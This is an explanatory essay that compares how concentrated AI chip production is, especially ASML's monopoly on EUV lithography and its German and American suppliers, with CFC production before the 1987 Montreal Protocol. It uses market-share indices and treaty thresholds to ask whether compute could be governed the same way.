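# The concentration of the AI chip supply chain compared with CFC production in the 1980s

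## What is being compared, and how is an AI chip made?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the stratosphere, and governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty worked partly because few companies, in few countries, made CFCs, so a government that wanted to cut the supply knew whose plants to regulate. Some writers on AI policy hope that governments can limit the supply of chips that train and run AI systems in a similar way. That depends on whether any step in making those chips has as few producers.

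*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that several critical steps in the AI chip supply chain had fewer than three suppliers, and argued that this makes computing power easier to govern. Later proposals base treaties on the same concentration. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), monitors would watch the production of processors and memory, everything that happens to them afterwards, and the machines that print the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and argues that a halt is feasible because there are only a handful of chip factories, packaging plants, memory makers and suppliers of printing machines. These lists group together steps that differ considerably in who does the work and what a supplier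 could withhold.

Industry used CFCs as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners, and also in aerosols, foams and solvents. In 1974 scientists proposed that CFCs might destroy stratospheric ozone, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. The original text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), set each producing state one ceiling on production (the amount made minus the amount destroyed by approved methods) and another on consumption (production plus imports minus exports). Both covered five CFCs, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. The ceilings were set at the 1986 level from mid-1989 and were to fall to 80 percent of that level in July 1993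 and 50 percent in July 1998, with some extra production allowed, chiefly to supply developing countries. Developing countries that used little could delay their own cuts by ten years. Parties also had to ban imports of CFCs from states outside the treaty. The parties later tightened the schedule. In the version of *Article 2A* that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now publishes, both ceilings drop to zero from 1996, except for uses the parties agree are essential and for production to meet developing countries' basic needs; that production had to end by 2010.

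### From a design to a data centre

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU). According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia designs its accelerators and hires other companies for every phase of manufacturing. Tracing how one accelerator is made therefore covers most of the industry.

Design begins with a specification of what the chip should calculate, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers turn this into a circuit of billions of transistors, partly using ready-made blocks licensed from companies such as Arm. Because they cannot do this by hand, they use electronic design automation software to simulate the circuit, check it for errors and prepare the physical layout. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) lists Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens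 EDA as the main commercial suppliers of this software. The finished design is a set of files. Several companies besides Nvidia produce such designs. AMD sells rival accelerators, Broadcom helps large customers design their own, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres.

The physical chip starts as a wafer, a thin disk of ultra-pure silicon. The Japanese companies Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO are major suppliers. The wafer goes to a fabrication plant, or fab, where machines build up the circuit film by film. In the cycle Lin describes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a deposition tool first lays a thin film of material on the wafer. A lithography machine then uses a photomask, a plate that carries one part of the design, to project a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. Etching tools carve the pattern into the film, cleaning tools remove the debris, and the next film goes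 on top. Making a chip takes more than a thousand process steps, and some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited by Marciniak.

Proposals for AI treaties mention lithography more than any other step in chipmaking. The finest patterns need EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. The older method, DUV lithography, uses deep ultraviolet light. ASML and Nikon of Japan both sell DUV machines, and a chipmaker can produce fairly advanced chips with them, though with more steps and more waste. Besides lithography machines, a fab needs a complete line of other equipment, including deposition, etching and inspection tools. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron are leading suppliers of deposition and etching tools, and KLA is a leading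 supplier of inspection equipment.

Production does not use up these machines, so a limit on new deliveries would not immediately stop a fab that already has them. The fab could keep making chips as long as it had spare parts, service, and a continuing supply of wafers and chemicals.

A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the leading one, and Nvidia says it also uses Samsung of South Korea. A foundry uses chemicals and the customer's design to turn blank wafers into patterned ones, each carrying many copies of the processor. Each copy is called a die once it is cut from the wafer. Some dies do not work, and the share that do is called the yield. Raising the yield takes know-how that a newcomer cannot simply buy along with the equipment. This is one reason *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli,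 Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes chip manufacturing as an oligopoly with high barriers to entry.

Other factories make the memory. A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several memory dies stacked together and placed right beside the processor. The main makers are SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and Nvidia buys from all three. Each new accelerator needs new stacks, so memory resembles CFCs more than lithography machines do in this respect. A company that stops shipping memory stops the next accelerator, not just the next factory.

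Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece with very fine wiring that carries signals between them. The assembly is mounted on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. Ibiden and Shinko Electric of Japan are important suppliers of substrates, and companies such as ASE and Amkor also package and test chips. Packaging used to be a fairly minor final step, but it now affects speed, heat and power use, and a mistake can ruin several expensive dies at once. The finished package is what people usually mean by "an AI chip".

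An accelerator has to be built into a server before it can be used. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron mount accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers and racks, while Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro sell servers under their own names. One of Nvidia's liquid-cooled Blackwell systems connects 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, server assembly is the hardest part of the chain to trace, because a server has thousands of cheaper components and assembly takes place in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.

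Finally, a data-centre operator, often Amazon, Microsoft or Google, installs the racks, connects them with high-speed networks and supplies electricity and cooling. The operator uses the resulting computing time or rents it to others. A shortage of network switches or power equipment can leave finished accelerators idle.

### Measuring how few is few

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls each such step a layer, meaning a market with its own structure, and measures all the layers on the same scale. The scale starts from market share, which is one firm's share of everything sold in a market over some period. Counting firms would be misleading, because a market with three suppliers might have three equal firms or one very large firm and two small ones.

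The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) deals with this by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the squares, which gives large firms disproportionately more weight. Albert Hirschman and Orris Herfindahl developed it independently. Hirschman used its square root in 1945 to study patterns of trade, and Herfindahl applied the index to the American steel industry in a 1950 dissertation (ProMarket, 2024).

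Suppose three firms have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market. The squares are 2,500, 900 and 400, which add up to an HHI of 3,800. A single firm with the whole market would score 10,000, the maximum. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. American competition agencies generally treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024). They chose that threshold for judging mergers, and it has no special meaning for a treaty.

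The index also doesn't show how many firms a treaty would have to include. In a second invented market, one firm has 61 percent and thirty-nine others have 1 percent each. The HHI is 3,760, almost the same as before, but an agreement covering 80 percent of output would need twenty firms in this market and only two in the first. The smallest number of firms (or of states) that together control a stated share of output is called the coalition count. A comparison between CFCs and chips needs both the HHI and the coalition count.

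The choice of unit and the treatment of firms that a source groups as "others" can both change the result. Shares usually refer to revenue, but the Protocol limited CFCs by weighted quantity. If two chip firms each ship a hundred accelerators and one charges three times as much as the other, they have equal shares by number, for an HHI of 5,000, and shares of 75 and 25 percent by revenue, for an HHI of 6,250. For firms grouped as "others", Akimitsu includes their sales in the market total but adds no squared term for them, which gives a lower bound on the HHI. In the market of 50, 30 and 20 percent, if the last 20 percent were reported only as "others", this method would give 3,400, while the true figure could be as high as 3,800.

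### Where the market ends

The boundary of the market usually matters more than either, because a firm can have all of a narrow market but only a modest part of a wide one. The US Department of Justice's *Market Definition* describes several ways to set this boundary. Courts look at practical signs such as a product's peculiar uses, its distinct customers and prices, or its unique production facilities. They also use the hypothetical monopolist test to check whether a single company that controlled every product inside the proposed boundary could profitably worsen its terms, or whether too many buyers would switch to something outside it.

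Whether EUV and DUV machines belong in the same market depends on which chips a treaty means to limit. If it covers only the most advanced processors, EUV may well be a separate market, with one seller. If it also covers older processors that are still useful for AI, Nikon's customers and everyone who already owns a DUV machine are relevant too. Akimitsu considers the market boundary settled, arguing that each layer of the AI supply chain is a single step that users cannot substitute around. That seems too quick, because Lin notes wide reports that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, made seven-nanometre chips with DUV equipment.

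Accelerators raise a similar problem. A count of chips sold between companies leaves out those that Google designs for its own data centres, even though they do the same work. A limit on AI computing would presumably have to include them.

### Which state a supplier belongs to

A treaty binds states, so someone has to decide which state each supplier counts towards. A company may have its headquarters in one country and its plants in another, and may also have to obey the laws of a third.

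The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, a public database of the advanced chip industry, assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. According to its documentation, this makes the tool less useful for locating production. A company's nationality can also be ambiguous. Arm is based in the United Kingdom but has a Japanese owner. Lin counts its share as British, while a strict ultimate-parent rule would make it Japanese.

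A company and the plants that make its products can be in different countries. Nvidia is based in California, but its supply chain is still mainly in Asia. TSMC is Taiwanese but has a plant in Arizona. A government can inspect or close any plant on its own territory, whoever owns it, but has much less power over plants abroad.

Jurisdiction, the legal power to give orders and punish disobedience, can extend further than either. The United States uses export controls, laws that require a government licence to send specified goods, software or knowledge abroad. Since October 2023, its controls on Nvidia's more powerful chips have also applied to buyers anywhere whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. In February 2026, the US government licensed small shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip to particular Chinese customers, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United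 States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff on arrival. The Netherlands and Japan have their own controls on EUV machines and some DUV machines. The buyer's government can also block imports. When Nvidia reported the H200 licence, it did not yet know whether China would let the chips in.

The Montreal Protocol limited each country's production according to the plants on its territory, whatever the nationality of their owners. Counting AI chips the same way would credit the United States only with the chips made there. That would be a strange result, because American export licences already help decide where Nvidia's chips may go.

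## How concentrated was CFC production in the 1980s?

The largest producer was DuPont, an American chemical company that sold CFCs under the name Freon. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts its share in the mid-1970s at more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of world capacity. Those figures are about a decade older than the 1987 treaty, and the market shifted in between. The United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, while European companies went on selling them for spray cans. The paper estimates that DuPont and the other American producers lost about 20 percent of the global market as a result.

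The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave each American producer a baseline allowance for its output in 1986, the year against which the Protocol measured its cuts. The Code of Federal Regulations still lists the amounts in *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*. DuPont's allowance was about 166,000 tonnes out of 329,000, or 50 percent. Allied-Signal had 25 percent, Pennwalt and Racon had 16 percent between them, and Kaiser Chemicals had 9 percent. Pennwalt and Racon both later became part of the French company Elf Atochem.

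The Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) calculated an HHI of 2,958 for the United States, equivalent to 3.4 firms of equal size. It used each company's share of the permits to sell CFCs in the country, including a few small importers. DuPont had 46 percent, and DuPont, Allied-Signal and Pennwalt together had 83 percent. The market was highly concentrated by any usual standard, but these figures cover only the United States.

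*DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (1986), an article in the environmental newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, put DuPont's global share at 20 to 25 percent but gave no source. Production figures that governments later reported suggest the lower end of the range, as the estimates below show.

### Five producers, or twenty-five?

Counts of CFC producers vary from "fewer than half a dozen" to more than twenty, mostly because people have counted different things.

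The lowest count refers to "major" producers and fits the big multinationals: DuPont and Allied-Signal in the United States, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany. But there is no agreed size at which a producer becomes major, and these five made only about half of the world's CFCs.

Another common count is five, which covers the American companies just described. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, lists seven companies in the United States because the list also includes ICI's American subsidiary and Great Lakes Chemical. Those two made halons, fire-extinguishing chemicals that the Protocol also limited.

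Thirteen CFC producers founded two joint programmes in late 1987 and early 1988 to test possible substitutes, one for toxicity and the other for environmental effects. Membership had grown to seventeen by the mid-1990s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. These figures include only companies that chose to join, and a producer with no plans to sell substitutes had little reason to do so.

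The closest thing to a census of CFC producers came from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group that collected production data from companies around the world. Its *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981) names 19 companies that were still reporting. By 1986 the number was 21, according to UNEP's *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity*. The association listed DuPont's Canadian company and Mitsui Fluorochemicals of Japan, in which DuPont was a partner, separately from DuPont. It put a few Indian and Argentine companies in a separate table and included none from the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe or China. Adding the missing producers, and counting each communist state as one, gives roughly 25.

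The same list gives a minimum number of plants. It includes the foreign subsidiaries that reported production, such as DuPont's in the Netherlands, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, and Hoechst's in Spain and Brazil. Counting one plant per company in each country where it reported production gives 32 plants in 15 countries. The real number was higher, since DuPont alone had several plants in the United States.

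### Output by region

In 1986 the companies reporting to the association made 749,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types. McDonald divides this into 372,000 tonnes in the European Economic Community (EEC), 238,000 in the United States and 139,000 elsewhere. The American figure closely matches the EPA allowances for the same two chemicals, which add up to 238,560 tonnes.

These totals are incomplete. The Soviet Union had published no figures since 1975, so the association extrapolated from the old ones and added 15 percent for the rest of Eastern Europe. It had no figure for China. The totals also exclude the other three CFCs in the treaty. Use of one of them, CFC-113, was growing quickly. Electronics factories used it as a solvent to clean circuit boards, and it made up almost half of Japan's CFC shipments in 1986.

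Better figures were hard to get before the treaty. UNEP sent more than 170 requests for information before a 1986 workshop and received 18 replies. In December 1987 a British minister told Parliament that there was no separate production figure for the United Kingdom (Hansard, 1987). Britain's two manufacturers supplied their data to the government in commercial confidence (Hansard, *Ozone depleting chemicals*). The small number of companies made the industry easy to regulate, but it also made production hard for outsiders to measure. In Britain, a published national total would have let each producer calculate the other's output.

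The Protocol required its members to report their production, and UNEP later published the 1986 figures by country. The figures below cover all five CFCs and are in the treaty's weighted tonnes, which count a tonne of CFC-11 as 1, a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6. UNEP's total omits Greece, but the table includes it.

| Producer | 1986 production (weighted tonnes) | Share of world |
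|---|---|---|
| EEC | 443,000 | 41.4% |
| – Germany | 124,000 | 11.5% |
| – United Kingdom | 102,000 | 9.5% |
| – France | 71,000 | 6.6% |
| – Italy | 57,000 | 5.3% |
| – Netherlands | 42,000 | 3.9% |
| – Spain | 34,000 | 3.1% |
| – Greece | 14,000 | 1.3% |
| United States | 311,000 | 29.0% |
| Japan | 120,000 | 11.2% |
| Soviet Union (Russia) | 105,000 | 9.8% |
| Canada | 19,000 | 1.8% |
| Australia | 15,000 | 1.4% |
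| Czechoslovakia (Czech Republic) | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Developing countries | 56,000 | 5.2% |
| World | 1,072,000 | 100% |

The American row is very reliable, because weighting the EPA allowances company by company gives the same total to within a tonne. The Soviet row is much less reliable. In 1991 UNEP noted that the Soviet Union had submitted 1990 data in place of 1986 data, and asked for clarification.

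On these figures, the association's 749,000 tonnes were about 70 percent of what the treaty limited. UNEP counted 24 producing countries, 14 industrialised and 10 developing, but most made very little. Seven states (the United States, West Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Italy) made 83 percent of the total. Even fewer parties had to agree, because the Protocol let the EEC act as a single party and share its limits among its members. The EEC, the United States and Japan together made 82 percent. The HHI for states is about 1,390 if each EEC member counts separately and about 2,780 if the EEC counts as one.

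### An index for the world's producers

Nobody published the output of every CFC company, so a worldwide HHI can only be estimated. But the national totals, the American company figures and the association's list of who produced where narrow the range considerably. In Italy, for example, Montedison was the only company on the list, so it can be credited with all Italian output. In Britain, ICI and ISC Chemicals must have produced 102,000 tonnes between them, though their individual shares are unknown.

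Two sets of assumptions give a reasonable range for the index. The first divides each country's output equally among the companies listed there. The second assigns each country's output to whichever listed company would raise the index most, and also assigns DuPont all production in the Netherlands, Canada and the developing countries. Both use the actual American figures, treat the Soviet Union as one producer, and count the two French companies on the 1980 list as one because they had become Atochem by 1986.

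| | Equal split | Most concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 18% | 25% |
| Soviet Union | 10% | 10% |
| Atochem | 8% | 8% |
| Allied-Signal | 8% | 7% |
| Hoechst | 7% | 15% |
| Kali-Chemie (West Germany) | 7% | – |
| Montedison | 5% | 5% |
| ICI | 5% | 10% |
| ISC Chemicals | 5% | – |
| Pennwalt | 4% | 4% |
| Japanese companies | four with 3% each | one with 11% |
| **HHI** | **about 790** | **about 1,330** |
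| **Producers needed for half of output** | **5** | **3** |
| **Producers needed for 80 percent** | **12** | **7** |

The second column is deliberately extreme, and the truth is probably nearer the first. DuPont certainly did not make all of China's and India's CFCs, and the association's list includes competitors in the Netherlands and Canada. DuPont's American plants alone made 14 percent of the world total, and its foreign plants probably brought this to about 18 percent. Counting a quarter of Japanese output as DuPont's, because of its partnership with Mitsui, would raise its share to about 21 percent and the index in the first column to about 890.

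A simpler calculation, which assumes that DuPont had 25 percent and twelve rivals split the rest equally, gives a similar index of about 1,090.

So CFC production was much less concentrated worldwide than within the United States. The worldwide index of 800 to 1,300 is well below the American threshold of 1,800. It is more accurate to say that each producing country had a handful of producers (five in the United States, four in Japan, and two each in Britain, Canada, Australia and Brazil) than that a handful of companies made the world's CFCs, as is usually said. For a treaty, this was almost as good as having only a handful worldwide, because each government had to deal only with the few producers on its own territory and not with all 25.

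### Why the plants were near their markets

CFCs were cheap and bulky. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that transport was expensive relative to their price, so companies built plants close to large markets. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the market at $2.7 billion a year. If that was the world market, a kilogram sold for $2 to $3, which left little to cover the cost of shipping a pressurised liquid across an ocean.

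The trade figures mostly support this, and they show that transport costs discouraged trade in CFCs without preventing it. In 1986 the United States made 311,000 weighted tonnes and used 306,000. Japan made 120,000 and used 118,000, and the Soviet figures are similarly close. The EEC, however, made 443,000 tonnes and used only 302,000, so about a third of its output went abroad. Some of the buyers were rich countries with no plants of their own, such as Switzerland and Sweden.

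This geography helps explain why the industry looks concentrated within a single country but fairly dispersed across the world. It also meant that the governments of the countries that used the most CFCs could generally inspect the plants themselves. AI chips are so valuable for their weight that shipping costs hardly matter, so a few factories in one place can supply the whole world. This allows production to be much more concentrated, but it leaves most countries that use the chips with no factory to regulate.

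### Why governments regulated producers

McDonald puts the loss of CFCs during production at less than 2 percent. The rest escaped later, when people used, tested or threw away the products. A regulator concerned only with where the pollution occurred would have targeted the users.

CFCs had a great many users, from small refrigerator repair businesses to large electronics manufacturers, and Falkner argues that these users were too diverse even to coordinate among themselves. Honduras, which made no CFCs, told UNEP that 117 of its industries used them. According to McDonald, each country's production and trade were controlled because CFC users were widely dispersed and extremely difficult to monitor.

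Limiting CFC production was a fair substitute for controlling emissions directly. Almost nobody recovered or destroyed used CFCs, so nearly every tonne produced eventually reached the atmosphere.

Governments had also tried banning particular uses. Production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by the reporting companies peaked at 813,000 tonnes in 1974, when aerosols were the largest use. As companies switched to other propellants and the American ban took effect, output fell below 600,000 tonnes in 1982. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams then brought it back to 806,000 tonnes by 1987. Ambler (1986) had pointed out in *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies*, a paper for UNEP's workshop, that a ban on one use does nothing to restrain the others and may even encourage them for a while by making CFCs cheaper.

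Ambler, a British trade official, also pointed out that enforcement costs less when there are fewer companies to regulate. The EPA estimated that prescribing technical controls for every plant and user would cost industry $227 million at the start and $122 million in each later year. Tradable permits would cost $1 million to $1.9 million at the start and $1 million to $23.6 million in each later year. The EPA chose permits and gave almost all of them to the five American producers.

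The Federal Trade Commission's economists saw a drawback in that choice. The few companies holding permits might leave some unused to keep prices high. The economists recommended auctioning the permits and suggested that the EPA keep the power to take back any that a producer hoarded. They still thought permits much better than supervising each user, and that seems right, because overcharging by producers would have hurt buyers but would not have put more CFCs into the air.

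### How many states had to join

The Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states, representing at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The consumption requirement was harder to meet than the requirement for eleven states, which the EEC's twelve members could satisfy on their own.

It counted consumption, which gave weight to countries that imported CFCs as well as those that made them, and it included halons. For this purpose UNEP estimated world consumption at 1.14 million tonnes, without weighting for ozone damage, so the treaty needed countries that had used about 760,000 tonnes. UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) later raised the total to 1.17 million tonnes and gave the main shares:

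- United States: 28.2 percent
- EEC: 27.1 percent
- Japan: 11.3 percent
- Soviet Union: 10.8 percent

The United States, the EEC and Japan together accounted for 66.6 percent, just under two-thirds of the revised total and just over two-thirds of the original one. Their agreement was therefore nearly enough to bring the treaty into force, provided the EEC's members ratified individually.

Neither the United States nor the EEC could strictly have blocked the treaty alone. Without the United States, the remaining countries accounted for 72 percent of consumption, so the treaty could have taken effect if almost all of them had joined. If both had stayed out, it could not have taken effect. The threshold protected countries that ratified early from having to cut production while most of the world carried on as before.

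The Montreal Protocol did not require every producer to take part. China and India both made CFCs, and neither had joined by May 1991, more than two years after the treaty took effect. By then its members represented 93 percent of 1986 consumption.

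## Why does only ASML make EUV lithography machines?

No CFC producer had more than about a quarter of the world's output, whereas ASML is, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report for 2025, still the only manufacturer of EUV machines. Akimitsu therefore gives leading-edge lithography (meaning EUV) the maximum score of 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration.

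Chipmakers want EUV light because a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The Rayleigh criterion gives the width of the finest feature that a machine can print in one exposure:

width = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ depends on how well the chipmaker has tuned the process. It cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines, and 0.3 is demanding but realistic. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines because they keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35. At a k₁ of 0.3, they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. At the same k₁, a standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, can print lines about 12 nanometres wide. ASML's newer "High-NA" machines raise the aperture to 0.55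 and reach about 7 nanometres. Names such as "seven-nanometre chip" are labels for a generation of manufacturing and do not match any of these widths.

### From a droplet of tin to a printed wafer

No lamp produces enough light at 13.5 nanometres, so the machine generates it from tin. A nozzle shoots tiny droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber, and a laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the plasma's temperature at 220,000 degrees Celsius and the rate at 50,000 droplets a second.

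A curved mirror collects the light and sends it into the rest of the machine. DUV machines use glass lenses, but glass absorbs EUV light, and so does air. The light therefore has to travel through a vacuum and bounce from mirror to mirror. Ordinary mirrors would absorb it too, so EUV mirrors have a stack of layers, usually alternating molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the layers are spaced so that the reflections add up.

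Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten mirrors. This is why the source has to be so bright. The mirrors also have to be smooth to a small fraction of a nanometre, because any bump would scatter light and blur the pattern.

The mask is also a mirror, with the chip's pattern laid on top in a material that absorbs EUV light. The reflected light carries the pattern to another set of mirrors, which shrink the pattern, usually to a quarter of its size, and focus it on the wafer.

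The wafer sits on a stage that moves in step with the mask, so the light sweeps across one small area at a time. Each new pattern must line up with the ones already on the wafer to within a nanometre or two, or the circuit will not work. ASML's current standard model handles 220 wafers an hour, about one every 16 seconds.

The light source and the mirrors were the hardest parts to develop. Nikon already made fast, precise wafer stages for its DUV machines, but nobody had a bright enough source. Chipmakers needed roughly 250 watts of EUV light to print wafers at a worthwhile speed, and sources in the early 2010s produced a small fraction of that. ASML reached 250 watts in 2017 and demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025. A competitor would have to solve both problems, because even a machine with excellent mirrors can't print wafers profitably if its source is too weak.

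### How ASML outlasted its competitors

The Dutch electronics company Philips and ASM International set up ASML as a joint venture in 1984. According to Dylan, government subsidies paid for about half of ASML's research budget in its early years.

Much of the early work on EUV took place in American government laboratories. In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for it, and Intel stepped in with a private consortium called EUV-LLC. ASML began investing in EUV around the same time and formed a European consortium with the German optics company Zeiss in 1998. The two consortia merged in 1999. Intel supported the merger because it wanted more potential suppliers of the machines.

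Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that then led the lithography market, were the obvious other candidates, but Dylan writes that tensions between the United States and Japan kept them out of the consortium. Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, was already a member. Two years after the merger, ASML bought Silicon Valley Group and its EUV licence, and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

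Intel had hoped for several suppliers, but the Japanese companies were excluded and ASML bought the American one. That left ASML with the best access to the research long before anyone knew whether EUV would work in a factory.

Nikon and Canon built experimental EUV machines in the 2000s, but neither brought one to market, which would have meant paying for many more years of research. ASML introduced its present line of EUV machines in 2013 and shipped the first one meant for high-volume production only in 2018, about twenty years after forming its consortium with Zeiss. According to Dylan, estimates of the total development cost run to tens of billions of dollars. Canon has since focused on nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it. The stamps have to carry tiny features without wearing out, a problem Dylan considers unsolved.

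ASML could not easily pay for EUV alone. In 2012 its three largest customers agreed to invest in it. Intel took 15 percent of the company, TSMC 5 percent and Samsung 3 percent, for about €3.85 billion in total, and they promised about €1.38 billion more for research. These companies needed EUV machines most, so any competitor would have had to raise similar sums without its most important potential customers.

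In the same year, ASML agreed to buy Cymer, the Californian company developing the light source. The weak source was delaying the whole programme, and the purchase, completed in 2013, gave ASML direct control over the source's development.

Dylan attributes the monopoly to persistent engineering, acquisitions and historical accident. The order of events suggests that accident mattered most at the start, when politics narrowed the field, and engineering mattered most later. Limited access to patents may have kept competitors out in 2001, but patents expire, and ASML lists their expiry among its business risks. A competitor starting today would mainly lack two decades of practice and suppliers willing to work with it. CFC makers faced no such difficulty, since companies in 24 countries were producing the chemicals by 1986.

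### The suppliers behind ASML

ASML designs and assembles its machines but buys about 80 percent of the parts, measured by cost, from other companies. It has about 900 suppliers of parts and modules. Many components have only one supplier, particularly in EUV machines, where the parts are so specialised that paying a second company to make them would rarely be economical.

ASML depends on Zeiss more than on any other supplier. Zeiss's subsidiary Carl Zeiss SMT is the only source of ASML's mirrors, lenses and other critical optics, for both DUV and EUV machines, and the two companies have an exclusive arrangement. ASML says that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines it can make, and that if it went without Zeiss's optics for a prolonged period, it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Measured by number of firms, ASML and Zeiss are therefore both monopolists.

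Trumpf, another German company, makes the laser that hits the tin droplets, and Cymer builds the rest of the light source in San Diego. Each source has more than 450,000 parts, and according to Dylan no other pair of companies can make one.

Three states therefore have something on their territory that EUV production cannot do without:

- The Netherlands has ASML's headquarters and main factories.
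- Germany has Zeiss and Trumpf, as well as an ASML factory in Berlin.
- The United States has Cymer's plant in San Diego and an ASML factory in Wilton, Connecticut, on the former Silicon Valley Group site.

Cymer makes the light source in the United States but has a Dutch owner, so whether the light source counts as American or Dutch depends on whether suppliers are classified by plant location or by parent company. The United States is also connected to EUV through the original research, which ASML uses under a licence from the Department of Energy to make its machines.

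ASML also manufactures in South Korea and Taiwan, though it does not single out those sites as irreplaceable in its report. China also has some influence, because ASML's machines contain magnets made with rare earths, metals whose export China has restricted. ASML began preparing for such restrictions in early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers in 2025.

*The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to*, an opinion post, points out that ASML and Zeiss are both in the European Union, which could therefore stop exports of the machines and the optics. But the post leaves out the American light source. The United States could also stop EUV production by withholding it.

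If Britain had closed its CFC plants in 1986, French and German plants could have filled the gap, so stopping production required nearly every large producer to agree. Production of new EUV machines, by contrast, depends on three states, and any one of them could halt it by itself.

### How many machines, at what price?

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 the year before, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Four of the 48 were High-NA machines for customers' research sites, and the rest were standard machines. ASML expects High-NA machines to start supporting mass production in 2027. These figures count machines in the year ASML recorded the revenue. That can be later than the delivery, because some machines are partly tested at the customer's site, and ASML records the sale only after the customer formally accepts the machine.

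ASML's output is growing quickly. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to increase that by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85, and was considering a similar increase for 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported that by October ASML had concluded these increases would not meet demand in either year. Trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) reported that some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

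A standard EUV machine costs between €170 million and €200 million and a High-NA machine about €350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. The range for standard machines now looks low. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts 2025 EUV machine sales at €11.6 billion. If the four High-NA machines in that total cost €350 million each, the other 44 averaged about €230 million.

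Almost all EUV machines go to five chipmakers: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron. ASML's annual report does not name its largest customers, but the largest accounted for 24 percent of total sales in 2025, and the two largest for 38 percent. Chinese companies cannot get licences to buy EUV machines, but their purchases of ASML's other products and services made up 29 percent of its sales that year.

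ASML sold about 300 EUV machines from 2018 through 2025. Nearly all of them are probably still running, since about 95 percent of the lithography machines ASML has sold in the last thirty years are still in use. Making 65 more in 2026 would increase the number of EUV machines by about a fifth. There are few enough that an inspector could keep a list of every one in the world, which would have been hopeless for refrigerators filled with CFCs.

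### Service and spare parts

An EUV machine needs constant maintenance because its parts wear out and tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. A chipmaker that has paid more than €200 million for a machine wants to run it day and night, so ASML stations engineers at its customers' fabs. ASML has about 10,000 customer support employees, more than a fifth of its workforce.

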